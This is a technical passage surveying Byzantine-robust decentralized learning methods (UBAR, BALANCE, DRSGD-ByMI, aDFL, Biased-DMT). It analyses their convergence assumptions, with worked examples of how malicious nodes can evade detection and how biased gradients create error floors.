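Papers use the word "unbiased" for two different assumptions. The one used so far is E[g_i(x)] = ∇f_i(x), which means that node i's stochastic gradient equals, on average, the gradient of the node's own loss. Some proofs instead assume E[g_i(x)] = ∇f(x), which means that it equals, on average, the gradient of the shared objective.

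If both equations hold, then ∇f_i equals ∇f everywhere, the honest nodes' losses differ by at most a constant, and ζ is zero. In practice this means that all honest nodes draw their data from one distribution. One small exception occurs in least-squares regression, where a node with noisier labels has a higher loss but the same expected gradient. In the four-node line with minima at 0, 0, 10 and 10, exact gradients satisfy the first equation and violate the second by 5 at every node.

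If all honest nodes estimate the same gradient, an honest node does not need the network to converge. If it ignores every message, it runs ordinary stochastic gradient descent on the shared objective, and after T steps its average squared gradient norm is of order σ/√T. Cooperation among h honest nodes can improve this to σ/√(hT) by averaging out noise, but it cannot lead to a better objective.

The second assumption is also stricter than requiring all nodes' data to come from the same distribution, because real nodes have limited data. Suppose each node holds N examples from a common distribution and samples from them repeatedly. Its stochastic gradients are unbiased estimates of the gradient of the loss on those N examples. At a fixed x, the expected squared difference between that gradient and the average over all honest nodes is at most σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of the gradient for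 a single example. So ζ² is small but not zero, and it would be zero only if nodes drew fresh examples at every step.

### UBAR and the single honest neighbour

Like Basil, UBAR, the rule that Guo and colleagues propose, has each node test other nodes' models on its own data, but it does so in two stages. A node first shortlists the neighbours whose models are closest to its own, taking as many as it believes to be honest. It then computes each shortlisted model's loss on the batch it has just drawn for its own gradient, and keeps the models that do at least as well as its own. If none does, it keeps the best one on the shortlist. The update is

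x_i ← αx_i + (1 − α) × (average of the kept models) − ηg_i,

where α is the weight that the node gives to its own model.

For example, suppose a node with loss ½x² holds the value 5 and its neighbours send 4, 7, 8 and 1,000. If three of the neighbours are assumed to be honest, the node shortlists 4, 7 and 8. Only 4 has a lower loss than 5, so with α = 1/2 the node moves to 4.5 and then takes its gradient step.

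Computing distances takes little computation, but an attacker can send a harmful model that is close to the honest ones. The loss test can detect such a model but takes a lot of computation, so the method runs it only on the models shortlisted by distance.

Guo and colleagues suggest that a node that does not know what share of its neighbours is honest can assume that only one is. Its shortlist then contains only the nearest model, which may well come from a malicious neighbour.

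This can make an honest node diverge. Consider a line of four nodes, M–X–Y–Z, in which M is malicious and the other three have the loss ½x². Y and Z have reached the optimum, 0, and X holds 1. M sends X 1.9, which is 0.9 away from X's value. Y's value is 1 away, so M takes the only place on X's shortlist. M's model is worse than X's, but X uses it because it has no other candidate. With α = 1/2 and η = 0.05, X moves to 1.4. If M keeps sending 1.9 times X's current value, X grows by 40% in every round and holds about 29 after ten rounds. Had it trained alone, it would hold 0.6. Y and Z stay at 0 because X's model fails their tests.

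X has one honest neighbour out of two, so its assumption about its neighbours is correct here and the attack still works. The fault lies in the last part of the rule, which makes a node accept a model that has just failed the test. If X kept its own model in such cases, M could not drive it away from the optimum in this example. (Nodes usually start from identical models, but noise soon creates the small differences that the attack needs.)

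The UBAR paper contains no convergence theorem, although its abstract claims that every honest node obtains a correct model with any number of malicious nodes. Its formal results are the theorem about how one attacker defeats plain averaging and a calculation showing that UBAR's computation grows in proportion to the number of neighbours. Zhang and colleagues also list UBAR as having no convergence theory. The evidence for UBAR comes from simulations, which did not include the attack above.

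### BALANCE and the assumption its proof never uses

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, propose a method called BALANCE that does come with convergence theorems. (RESIST is the work of a different Fang.) Nodes do not need to know how many of their neighbours are honest. Each node takes a gradient step, sends out the result, and accepts neighbour j's model if

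‖x_i − x_j‖ ≤ q e^(−κλ(t)) ‖x_i‖.

Here q and κ are positive constants, and λ(t) increases with the round number t. (The paper writes q as γ, but this γ is unrelated to the spectral gap.) In the experiments q is 0.3, κ is 1 and λ(t) is t/T, so a node accepts models that differ from its own by up to 30% of its own model's length at the start of training and up to 11% at the end. The node then gives its own model a weight of α and the average of the accepted models a weight of 1 − α. The formula does not cover a node that accepts no models, but presumably it keeps its own.

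Oddly, the test depends on the norm of the node's own model. If the best parameters are close to zero, a node that approaches them accepts almost no other nodes, even when the honest nodes agree closely.

The two theorems rest on five assumptions, which have very different roles in the proof.

| Assumption | Use in the proof |
|---|---|
| The shared objective is strongly convex | Only in the first theorem, where it turns small gradients into closeness to the optimum |
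| The shared objective is smooth | Limits how much the loss can change in one step |
| Stochastic gradients are unbiased for the shared objective, with variance at most σ² | Removes the noise term that is of the same order as the progress |
| Honest models have length at most R, and their true gradients have length at most G | Limits the harm from accepted models |
| The honest subgraph is connected | None |

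The third assumption is the strong version of unbiasedness. Fang and colleagues acknowledge in a remark that it means the data are identically distributed, and point out that their experiments do not require it.

The proof follows a single honest node and writes its update as

x_i ← x_i − ηg_i + (1 − α) × (average of x_j − x_i over the accepted neighbours).

Without the last term, this would be ordinary stochastic gradient descent on the shared objective. The acceptance test ensures that the last term is never longer than (1 − α)qR, whoever sent the models. Smoothness then gives, for η up to 1/(4L) and q up to G/((1 − α)LR),

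E f(x_i after the round) ≤ f(x_i) − (η/2) ‖∇f(x_i)‖² + 2Lη²σ² + 2(1 − α)qGR.

Adding this up over T rounds yields the theorem for non-convex losses. With F again for the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible one,

average of E‖∇f(x_i)‖² ≤ 2F/(ηT) + 4Lησ² + 4(1 − α)qGR/η.

For strongly convex losses with smallest curvature μ, and η also at most 1/μ, the other theorem bounds the excess loss after T rounds by

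(1 − μη)^T F + 2Lησ²/μ + 2(1 − α)qGR/(μη).

The proof does not use the connectivity assumption. It treats every accepted model as potentially harmful, whether it came from an honest or a malicious neighbour, so it also works for an honest node with only malicious neighbours. Fang and colleagues nevertheless call the assumption "critical" because it rules out such a node.

For the same reason, the theorems cannot show that cooperation helps. The neighbours appear only in the last term of each bound. That term vanishes when α is 1, meaning the node does not use its neighbours' information, so the best guarantee is for a node that trains alone.

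The limit on harm is also weak. The fourth assumption implies that the squared gradient is at most G², so the non-convex bound adds information only if its last term is smaller than G². This requires (1 − α)qR to be less than ηG/4, which means that the neighbours' pull in each round must be shorter than a quarter of the largest possible gradient step. In the MNIST experiments, where η is 0.0003, G would have to be more than 2,000 times R. At the largest q that the theorem allows, the last term is at least 16G². A smaller step size makes it larger, because η is in the denominator.

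Fang and colleagues conclude that attacks do not hurt the convergence rate. This holds for the first term in each bound, which shrinks as fast as it would without an attack. The last term does not shrink, because the proof replaces the acceptance threshold with its starting value. If λ(t) were t instead of t/T, a slightly more careful proof would give a non-convex bound whose last term vanishes as training continues. But the threshold would soon be so strict that nodes would accept nothing from each other, which again amounts to training alone.

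### Why the impossibility proof does not apply

He et al. proved that a connected honest subgraph is not enough to guarantee convergence, yet BALANCE has a convergence guarantee that doesn't assume one. The results are compatible because the impossibility proof relies on honest nodes that may hold different values, so clique A has to find out whether clique B's values match its own. If all honest nodes have the same data distribution, the optimum for A's data is also the optimum for B's, so the nodes in A don't need information from B to find it.

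The problem returns in a milder form when data are limited. Suppose that each node has N examples and that the nodes want to estimate the mean of the common distribution. If one example has variance v, the 100 nodes in clique A can achieve a variance of v/(100N) by themselves, and the two cliques could achieve v/(200N) together. A malicious node can still imitate a third clique if its invented values are plausible for a sample from the same distribution, and the nodes in A cannot tell which of the other two cliques is real. If they ignore both to be safe, they lose half the available data and their variance doubles. With heterogeneous data, ignoring both could leave them with the optimum of the wrong objective.

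### Finding the malicious nodes and cutting them off

Under the same-data assumption, the remaining possible improvement is the noise reduction from pooling everyone's data. Zhang and colleagues try to achieve all of this reduction with a method called DRSGD-ByMI. Each node identifies its malicious neighbours once, cuts them off, and then uses plain averaging with the rest, instead of limiting the influence of suspicious models in every round. If the identification is correct, no error floor remains.

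The method can recognise an attacker only if honest nodes have identical data. When two honest nodes hold nearly the same model, their gradients then have nearly the same mean, so a neighbour whose gradients have a clearly different mean must be malicious. With heterogeneous data, an honest node could also fail this test, and Zhang and colleagues leave that case for future work.

Training begins with a warm-up of k₀ rounds, in which each node sets aside n of its examples and runs an existing robust method on the rest. The warm-up only has to bring the honest models close together, with a consensus error that shrinks almost as fast as 1/k₀. ClippedGossip and IOS achieve this where their own theorems apply, so the warm-up is still subject to those theorems' limits on malicious weight. The experiments also use UBAR and BALANCE for the warm-up, although neither paper proves that its method brings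 the honest models together.

In the detection phase, each node splits the examples it set aside into two halves, computes its average gradient on each half, and sends both gradients to its neighbours. The receiver applies a robust rule, such as the median, to the first-half gradients and obtains a centre c. In its simplest form, neighbour j's score is

S_j = ⟨g_j⁽¹⁾ − c, g_j⁽²⁾ − c⟩.

For an honest neighbour, the two differences are mostly independent noise, so the score is about as likely to be negative as positive. If a neighbour's data are corrupted, the same shift appears in both differences and makes the score large and positive. With one parameter and c = 0, differences of 0.2 and −0.1 from an honest neighbour give a score of −0.02, while differences of 3.1 and 2.8 from a corrupted one give 8.68. Comparing two halves avoids using p-values, which become unreliable when a model has many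 parameters and each node has few examples.

The node still has to choose a threshold r and cut off the neighbours that score above it. Since honest scores are symmetric around zero, the number of scores below −r estimates how many honest neighbours score above r. The node picks the smallest r at which this estimate is at most a chosen share, for example 20%, of the number of scores above r. Suppose that six honest neighbours score −0.6, −0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and four malicious ones score 6, 7, 8 and 9. At r = 0.4, one score lies below −r and five lie above r, so the share is 20%. The node therefore cuts off five neighbours, one of whom is honest.

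The share of honest nodes among those that a node cuts off is the false discovery proportion. The main detection theorem gives three guarantees, each with high probability:

- the node finds all its malicious neighbours;
- if it has many malicious neighbours, the false discovery proportion is at most slightly above the target;
- if it has few, it cuts off at most 2(log m)³ honest neighbours, where m is the number of nodes in the network.

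The third guarantee is necessary because the rule often removes a neighbour even when every neighbour is honest. Whenever the score farthest from zero is positive, which happens about half the time, the node removes at least the neighbour with that score. But the guarantee is useless in small networks. For m = 150, the size Zhang and colleagues test, 2(log m)³ is about 252, which is more than the number of nodes.

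### Attackers that the detection misses

The detection theorem assumes that a malicious node computes both of its gradients from bad data. A node that can send anything can evade detection by adding 3 to its first gradient and subtracting 3 from its second, which makes its score about −9. Nodes only cut off neighbours with large positive scores, so the attacker stays connected. Its negative score also raises the estimated number of false discoveries, which can protect other attackers.

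A malicious node can also escape detection by behaving honestly until the detection phase ends, because each node tests its neighbours only once. Zhang and colleagues describe attackers that change their behaviour over time as an open problem and suggest repeating the detection.

The theorem also requires the shift in a malicious node's gradients to exceed the noise in the honest ones. If n is 200, each half contains 100 examples, so the noise is about a tenth of that for a single example. If a fifth of the nodes have data that shift their gradients by slightly less than this, all in the same direction, and they escape detection, the network's average gradient will be wrong by about 2% of the single-example noise, however long training runs. The method therefore removes the error floor only if every malicious node's shift is large enough to detect.

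Failing to detect a single malicious neighbour can greatly reduce accuracy because the final phase has no robust rule. In tests on MNIST with 10% malicious nodes, one version of the method found all the malicious neighbours at 99.9% of honest nodes and reached 78.8% accuracy. Another version found them at every honest node and reached 97.4%. With 135 honest nodes and five runs, 99.9% corresponds to about one failure in 675. Part of the drop may come from how accuracy was measured, since the average model that the paper evaluates can include malicious nodes' own models when detection fails. The false discovery proportion was usually near or below the target of 20%, but it reached 42.8% in one setting.

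### Training on what is left

Each node decides for itself whose messages to ignore, so X may ignore Y while Y still listens to X, and the pruned network is therefore directed. The convergence theorem requires every honest node to have identified and cut off all its malicious neighbours. Honest nodes may also cut off some honest neighbours by mistake, as long as the honest nodes remain strongly connected.

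Zhang and colleagues prove that strong connectivity is likely to survive pruning if the honest subgraph is a random graph of m nodes in which any two have a link with probability p. Such a graph is almost certainly connected if the average number of links per node, about mp, is well above log m. If pruning removes at most a share β of each node's links, mp(1 − β) has to be well above log m. In the theorem, β is the larger of roughly the target false discovery proportion and 4(log m)³/((m − 1)p). The second quantity has to be below 1, which takes roughly 5,000 nodes when p = 1/2. The experiments use 150 nodes and p = 1/2, which makes it about 6.8, so the theorem does not apply. A typical node there has about 75 neighbours and can lose several without much risk to connectivity, but no theorem guarantees this.

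Sparse networks tolerate far fewer wrongly cut links. In a line of honest nodes, wrongly cutting a single link destroys strong connectivity. If the nodes' data distributions are identical, losing connectivity wastes data but does not change the objective.

The last phase must also correct for unequal influence, because the columns of the pruned mixing matrix no longer sum to 1. Push-sum would require each node to have a list of the nodes that still use its messages. In DRSGD-ByMI, the nodes instead estimate their own long-run influence by repeatedly averaging an auxiliary vector with one entry per node, and each node divides its gradient by its own entry. In an earlier example, node 1 had an influence of 1/7 and the other three nodes had 2/7 each. Node 1 would multiply its gradient by 7 and the others would multiply theirs by 3.5, so that all four gradients count equally.

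Let x̃ be the average of the honest models, weighted by influence. For a step size of 1/√(hT) and large enough T, the theorem gives

average of E‖∇f(x̃)‖² ≤ (20F + 4w²‖v‖²σ²L)/√(hT),

where v lists the nodes' influences and w is the largest factor by which any node rescales its gradient. The bound has no error floor, and the consensus error shrinks like 1/T.

Zhang and colleagues treat w and v as constants when they describe this as the optimal rate with linear speedup. But if h nodes have equal influence, each multiplies its gradient by about h, and w²‖v‖² is h² × 1/h = h. With unequal influence it is larger. The noise part of the printed bound is therefore at least 4σ²L√(h/T), which grows as honest nodes join. The method probably performs better than this bound. For equal influences, the standard proof for honest nodes gives a noise term of order Lσ²/√(hT) once the models are close together,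 which is the speedup that Zhang and colleagues describe.

### Adaptive learning rates without identical data

*Adaptive Decentralized Federated Learning for Robust Optimization* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the same-data assumption with a method called aDFL. Honest nodes may have different kinds of inputs, but the relation between inputs and outputs must be the same at all of them. For example, one hospital may treat mostly young patients and another mostly old ones, as long as patients with the same characteristics respond to a drug in the same way at both. The honest nodes' expected gradients can then differ at most values of x, but they are all zero at one common optimum.

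This common optimum also depends on the model being correct. If the true relation is y = x² and the nodes fit straight lines, a node with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 gets a slope of 1, and a node with inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2 gets a slope of 3, although the relation is the same at both. The theory excludes such cases by assuming that every honest node's own estimate approaches the same value as its data grow. An honest node could therefore reach the right answer alone, but with less precision.

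In aDFL, nodes keep averaging with all their neighbours, and only their learning rates differ. Node i multiplies its rate by

ω_i = exp(−λ‖∇f_i(x_init)‖),

where x_init is a reasonably good initial estimate of the optimum and λ is a positive constant. At such an estimate, a normal node has a small gradient, while a node with corrupted data usually has a large one because its own optimum lies elsewhere. If λ is 9.2, a node with a gradient of length 0.1 keeps 40% of its learning rate, and a node with a gradient of length 1 keeps 0.01%.

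Even a small share of corrupted nodes can matter when each node has a lot of data. Suppose 50 hospitals have 10,000 patients each, and one hospital's records are corrupted. Suppose also that the corrupted hospital's average gradient at the true optimum and the noise from a single patient are both of size 1. The squared error from the corruption is then about (1/50)², or 0.0004, while the variance of the pooled estimate is about 1/500,000, or 0.000002. More patients per hospital would reduce the variance but not the error from corruption.

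Wu and colleagues prove that aDFL can have what statisticians call the oracle property. As the amount of data grows, it becomes as accurate as an estimate from the pooled data of the normal nodes alone. Their paper advertises that this takes no strict conditions on a node's neighbours and no prior knowledge of who is reliable, but the theorem has other requirements:

- each node's loss is convex, and strongly so near the node's own optimum;
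- the columns of the mixing matrix sum to nearly 1;
- every corrupted node's average gradient at the common optimum exceeds some fixed size;
- the initial estimate is already close to that optimum.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet. A node cannot produce the initial estimate from its own data, because its gradient is zero at its own minimum whether or not the data are corrupted. Plain decentralized training can provide the estimate, but only if the share of corrupted nodes tends to zero as the amount of data grows. For a fixed share below one half, the nodes need a robust method that brings them close to the optimum and into very close agreement. Any conditions this method places on neighbours and connectivity then apply again, as with the warm-up in DRSGD-ByMI.

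The constant λ also has to be large enough to suppress the influence of corrupted nodes but small enough not to suppress that of normal ones. Ignoring constant factors, the theory requires λ to be between log N and √n/M^(1/8), where M is the number of nodes, n is the number of examples per node and N = nM. In the simulations with synthetic data, M and n are both 100, so the lower limit, 9.2, is above the upper limit, 5.6. With 100 nodes, the lower limit falls below the upper limit only once each node has about 350 examples. In practice, Wu and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation.

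aDFL allows more varied data but gives up protection against attackers in the usual sense. Its theory assumes that abnormal nodes have corrupted data but follow the protocol, in which each node computes its own ω_i and lowers its own learning rate. A malicious node can skip these steps or send its neighbours arbitrary models, which the averaging step will accept. The method can therefore handle a hospital with mislabelled records, but not one that an attacker controls.

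## Proofs for noisy and biased gradients

When all honest nodes estimate the same gradient, the heterogeneity floor disappears. Their messages still differ because each node computes its gradient on a different random batch, and these differences can also make malicious messages hard to distinguish from honest ones.

### Small shifts add up

Suppose a rule averages one-parameter gradients from 100 nodes, 10 of them malicious. The honest gradients have standard deviation σ, and the malicious ones are off by σ, always in the same direction. A shift of this size is unremarkable, since about a third of honest gradients lie at least that far from their mean if the noise is normal. It moves the average by 0.1σ, about as much as the honest noise does. But the noise changes direction every round and the shift does not. After 100 steps of size η, the noise has moved the model by about 0.95ησ and the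 shift has moved it by 10ησ. (The drift stops only when the pull of the true gradient balances it.)

Harmful messages are easier to hide when the model has many parameters. An honest gradient with a little noise in each of a million parameters is far from the mean, because the small distances add up. A harmful message can be closer to the mean than almost every honest one, so a rule that favors central messages will favor it.

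Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that rules without memory cannot solve this problem. They study training with a server, where all honest workers have the same loss. Their theorem covers every algorithm whose result stays the same when the senders' names are shuffled in each round. This includes the median, the trimmed mean and any other rule that uses only the current round's messages. For each such algorithm, there is a strongly convex problem on which the expected excess loss stays at least of order δσ²/μ however long the algorithm runs, where δ is the malicious share, σ² is the variance of the gradient noise and μ is the smallest curvature.

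A small example shows why. Let the loss have curvature 1, and compare two cases with 100 nodes:

- All nodes are honest. Each gradient equals x with probability 95% and x − 10 with probability 5%. The mean gradient is x − 0.5, so the optimum is 0.5.
- Ninety honest nodes always compute exactly x, so the optimum is 0. In each round some of the ten malicious nodes send x − 10, in numbers that imitate the first case.

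The unordered lists of gradients look the same, so any answer is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of the cases. The imitation fails in about 1% of rounds, when the first case produces more than ten unusual gradients, so the theorem requires the number of malicious nodes to grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

The two cases can be distinguished by which nodes sent the unusual gradients. After 100 rounds, a typical node in the first case has sent about five unusual gradients. In the second case, ten nodes have sent about 50 each and the others have sent none.

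The theorem is a worst-case result. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) cites it as a reason to use history, but explicitly does not claim that memoryless algorithms fail on every problem.

A method can use history by tracking how far each node drifts. In *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020), nodes that repeat a small shift move away from the honest median at a steady rate until they cross a threshold and are excluded from training. The same happened in a test in which 24 of 50 nodes were malicious and could shift the mean by about 1.5 standard deviations. Karimireddy and colleagues object that permanent exclusion is risky and that the theory requires bounded noise, which rules out even normally distributed noise.

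### Momentum and its costs

Karimireddy et al. prefer momentum. Each node keeps a running average of its own gradients,

m_i ← (1 − α)m_i + αg_i,

and uses m_i where it would otherwise use g_i. A gradient from k rounds ago has weight α(1 − α)^k in this average. If the true gradient stays fixed and the noise is independent from round to round, the variance of m_i settles at

α²σ² (1 + (1 − α)² + (1 − α)⁴ + …) = α/(2 − α) · σ².

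With α = 0.1, averaging leaves about 5% of the variance but does not reduce a shift that an attacker repeats every round. The shift of one standard deviation in the first example therefore becomes 4.4 standard deviations of the average, which is easy to notice. Karimireddy et al. prove that their lower bound does not apply when momentum is combined with any sufficiently robust rule.

The drawback of momentum is that it lags behind the true gradient. The gradients in m_i are on average (1 − α)/α rounds old, which is 9 rounds for α = 0.1 and 99 for α = 0.01. If the true gradient changes by v in every round, the momentum is off by 9v or 99v, respectively.

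A small α is therefore safe only if the model moves slowly. He and colleagues set α = 3ηL in ClippedGossip. The model moves by η‖m‖ per round, so the gradient changes by at most Lη‖m‖. Over a lag of at most 1/α rounds, the total change is at most about a third of ‖m‖, as long as ‖m‖ stays fairly steady. Longer runs use a smaller step size, which also makes α smaller. The noise then fades, so their error floor does not include σ².

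Noise still slows the training. The leading term in the paper's number of rounds is σ²(1/n + δmax)/ε², where n is the number of nodes and ε is the target for the squared gradient's excess over the floor. As printed, the theorem has an extra factor of 1/n, which the paper's comparison table omits. If the malicious weight δmax is 1%, the speedup from adding nodes largely ends at about 100 nodes.

Momentum also helps less in a sparse network than the 5% suggests. The nodes exchange models, and differences between models accumulate noise over about 1/γ rounds. Successive momenta share most of their gradients, so their noise cancels less than that of fresh gradients. For noise alone, momentum multiplies the variance of the slowest-shrinking pattern of disagreement by

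α/(2 − α) × (1 + (1 − α)(1 − γ)) / (1 − (1 − α)(1 − γ)).

With α = 0.1, this is 5% in a complete network, 33% in the four-node line and 76% in a ring of 20 nodes. A large reduction requires α to be well below γ, which makes the lag long.

Averaging gradients over time does not reduce the differences caused by nodes having different data, so an honest node with unusual data still looks unusual after many rounds. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026) bounds the spread of the honest momenta by a noise term and a heterogeneity term, and only the noise term carries the factor α/(2 − α).

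Memory can do harm if attackers move from node to node. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that their lower bound applies to every algorithm, with or without memory, if different nodes can be malicious in each round. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) shows how momentum fails in that setting. A node that recovers from an attack still carries the old malicious gradients in its average, and for α up to 1/6 at least 48% of their contribution remains after 2/(3α) honest rounds. An attacker that moves quickly enough keeps every node's momentum contaminated, even though most nodes are honest in any given round. In simulations with three workers and 3,000 rounds, such switching drove training towards poor solutions. Proofs that use momentum therefore require the set of malicious nodes to stay fixed, or nearly so.

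### What a constant bias does

Now drop the assumption that the gradients are right on average. Suppose that node i's stochastic gradient has the expected value ∇f_i + b_i, where b_i is a constant bias, and let b̄ be the average of the b_i. To keep the derivation short, suppose also that all nodes are honest and hold the same model x̄. Smoothness then gives, for a step size up to 1/L,

E f(x̄ after the step) ≤ f(x̄) − (η/2) ‖∇f(x̄)‖² + (η/2) ‖b̄‖² + Lη²σ²/(2n).

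Adding this up over T rounds yields

average of E‖∇f(x̄)‖² ≤ 2F/(ηT) + Lησ²/n + ‖b̄‖²,

where F is again the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible one. The noise term shrinks with the step size, but the bias term does not. No better proof could remove it, because training comes to rest where ∇f = −b̄, and there the squared gradient is exactly ‖b̄‖².

In the four-node line, where the nodes' minima are at 0, 0, 10 and 10, small steps bring the nodes to 5 − b̄. The table shows where the nodes settle when all links work, and where nodes 1 and 2 settle if they lose contact with nodes 3 and 4.

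| Bias | All four nodes | Isolated pair {1, 2} |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 |
| 1 at every node | 4 | −1 |
| 4 at node 1 | 4 | −2 |
| 4 at node 1 and −4 at node 2 | 5 | 0 |

A bias at one node thus has less effect in a larger connected group, because the other nodes dilute it. Biases at different nodes cancel only if they point in different directions. If they have a common cause, such as the same software error on every node, adding nodes doesn't help.

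A constant gradient bias b_i at node i has the same effect as replacing its loss f_i(x) with f_i(x) + ⟨b_i, x⟩. Node 1 with a bias of 4 behaves like an honest node whose minimum is at −4. The theorems on robust aggregation therefore still apply, but to the altered losses. The bias reduces accuracy by moving the optimum of these losses away from the true one, and it can also raise the heterogeneity, which makes malicious gradients harder to tell from honest ones. In the example, the bias at node 1 raises ζ² from 25 to 38. The same bias at every node leaves ζ² unchanged.

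### Bias that grows with the gradient

Not every bias is constant. Xu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Convergence for Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Biased Gradients*, assume that

‖E[g_i(x)] − ∇f_i(x)‖² ≤ M‖∇f_i(x)‖² + B².

The constant B limits the absolute bias and M the relative bias, which grows with the gradient.

Relative bias is harmless to a node that trains alone, as long as M is below 1, because the bias shrinks with the gradient. In a network with heterogeneous data, the local gradients do not vanish at the shared optimum; only their average does. In the four-node line, they are 5 at nodes 1 and 2 and −5 at nodes 3 and 4. If nodes 1 and 2 underestimate their gradients by 20%, the nodes settle at 5.56 instead of 5, but if all four underestimate by 20%, the errors cancel and the nodes still settle at 5. In general, relative bias can leave an error floor of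 order Mζ².

Compression is a common source of relative bias. To save bandwidth, a node may send only the largest entries of a vector, so that (3, 1) becomes (3, 0). If it keeps k of d entries, the squared error can be as large as 1 − k/d times the vector's squared length. For training with a server and malicious workers, *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) counters this bias by applying momentum twice. The second momentum average suppresses the compression bias and, when α is small, halves the remaining noise variance. The method's floor is κζ², where κ is the robust rule's constant.

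Clipping gradients to a maximum length τ also introduces bias. Suppose the minima in the four-node line are at 0, 0, 0 and 10, so that the optimum is 2.5. With τ = 1, node 4's clipped gradient has length at most 1, and the nodes settle at 1/3. *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning* derives an extra error of order (G − τ)² for strongly convex losses, where G > τ is the largest gradient length. This matches a known lower bound for clipped training.

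Some nodes cannot compute gradients, so they estimate them from two loss values as (f_i(x + s) − f_i(x))/s. For the losses in the four-node line, this estimate equals the true gradient plus a constant bias of s/2.

Unrepresentative sampling also biases gradients, and it is sometimes deliberate. Lim, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Local SGD for Efficient Deep Learning on Heterogeneous Systems*, train on a server that combines slow and fast processors. The fast ones get the examples with the highest losses, and their models get more weight in the average. Their method trained a small image classifier up to 32 times as fast as standard synchronized training, with nearly the same accuracy. So a controlled bias can be worth accepting, at least when all processors can read the same data and none is malicious.

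Whether corrupted data bias an honest node's gradients depends on which loss the gradients are meant to estimate. If a hospital has mislabelled records, its gradients are unbiased for the loss on those records but biased for the loss on correctly labelled ones. A theorem that assumes unbiased gradients may therefore apply to such a node, but its guarantee would be for a loss that includes the labelling errors.

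### Biased-DMT

Xu and colleagues published a method for biased gradients, Biased-DMT, in April 2026. It applies gradient tracking to momenta. In each round, every node i updates

x_i ← Σ_j W_ij x_j − ηv_i,

m_i ← (1 − α)m_i + αg_i(new x_i),

v_i ← Σ_j W_ij v_j + (new m_i − old m_i).

Each v_i thus estimates the network's average momentum. The method has no defence against malicious nodes, and the theory assumes that there are none.

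The theorem requires smooth losses, a connected network whose mixing matrix has rows and columns that sum to 1, and M ≤ 1/256. (The paper writes λ for α and ρ for γ.) It also requires α ≤ γ/(4√n) and a step size no larger than γα/(8L), among other limits. The average squared gradient then has a floor of

64Mζ² + 16B²,

up to a factor of at most 1.14 that tends to 1 as α shrinks. With purely absolute bias, M is zero and heterogeneity drops out altogether. With M at its limit, the first term is ζ²/4.

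The constants in the bound are loose. In the four-node line with a bias of 1 at every node, the squared gradient at the resting point is 1, while the bound is 16. With a bias of 4 at node 1 alone, the squared gradient is again 1, but the bound rises to 256 because B must cover the largest bias at any node and the theorem does not account for cancellation between nodes. The limit on M is also strict, since a compressor that keeps the largest entries is guaranteed to satisfy it only if it drops no more than one entry in 256.

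Xu et al. present the absence of ζ² as an advantage over plain decentralized SGD, and it is one when the step size is constant. With a bias of 1 at every node and a step size of 0.1, plain decentralized SGD leaves the four nodes at 2.04, 2.95, 5.05 and 5.96, whereas the only fixed point of Biased-DMT has every node at 4. But if the step size shrinks as runs get longer, the disagreement between nodes vanishes under plain decentralized SGD too, and both methods have the same floor, ‖b̄‖².

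The paper also has a corollary claiming linear speedup with no lasting penalty for a sparse network. It sets α = √(n/T) and η = α/(16L), but this η satisfies the theorem's condition η ≤ γα/(8L) only if γ is at least 1/2, and few sparse networks come close to that. Setting η = γα/(8L) repairs the argument but multiplies the leading term by 1/(2γ). On a ring of 20 nodes with weights of 1/3, this factor is about 15, so the same guarantee takes more than 200 times as many rounds. The corollary also needs T ≥ 16n²/γ², which is about 6 million rounds on that ring.

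Xu and colleagues tested the method on such a ring of 20 nodes, using a two-class prediction problem on the public dataset a9a with a non-convex penalty and batches of 64 examples. They sorted the data by class to make the nodes as different as possible, and added errors with a nonzero mean to every gradient. Biased-DMT reached a lower training loss than biased decentralized SGD, decentralized SGD with momentum, and gradient tracking. With larger biases, the loss levelled off at a higher value, as the theory predicts. The results are reported as curves, without a table of final losses.

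The experiments provide little evidence about the theorem's conditions. With weights of 1/3, the theorem requires α to be at most 0.0018 and the step size to be at most about 0.000007/L, but Xu et al. tuned both by search. All nodes also drew their errors from the same distribution, so the experiments did not test relative bias or biases that differ between nodes.

### Robust rules add bias of their own

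Even if every gradient is unbiased, a robust aggregation rule can push the mean model in a wrong direction.

When the noise is skewed, the median of the gradients is a biased estimate of their mean. In an example by Karimireddy et al., gradients have the density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1. As the number of nodes grows, the plain average approaches the true mean of 1.5, but the median approaches about 1.26, even though no node is malicious. Karimireddy et al. also trained a model on handwritten digits where half the examples showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and so on. Gradients from the same digit resemble each other, so aggregation rules that favor central values discarded those from rare digits as outliers, and the model learned only the two most common digits.

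In the paper that proposed IOS, Wu and colleagues (not the team behind aDFL) analyse this kind of bias for peer-to-peer networks. They compare a rule's output at node i with a weighted average x̂_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j over the honest models alone. The weights in each row sum to 1, and the rule has a constant r such that

‖output − x̂_i‖ ≤ r × (largest distance from x̂_i to an honest model the node can see).

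(The paper writes ρ for r.) Let x_j be the models after the gradient step, c_j the sum of column j of W, and e_i the difference between node i's output and x̂_i. With h honest nodes, aggregation moves their mean by

(1/h) Σ_j (c_j − 1)x_j + (1/h) Σ_i e_i.

Without a robust rule and with columns that sum to 1, both parts would be zero. Wu et al. trace the lasting error to three sources:

- The estimation error comes from the e_i, the rule's imperfect response to attacks, and contributes r²h.
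- The mixing error comes from columns that do not sum to 1, and contributes χ² = (1/h) Σ (c_j − 1)².
- The consensus error is the disagreement among honest models, which magnifies the other two.

Smaller steps do not remove the first two. As with ClippedGossip, they shrink the false movement of the mean and the honest step by the same factor, so the effect is that of a biased gradient. If r is small enough for the nodes to come to agree, the floor is of order

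(r²h + χ²)(1 + Δ)(σ² + ζ²),

where Δ reflects the consensus error, and ζ² has to cover the most unusual honest node rather than the average one. Here σ² appears in an error floor although the gradients are unbiased. Wu and colleagues note that momentum or other ways of reducing variance could remove it.

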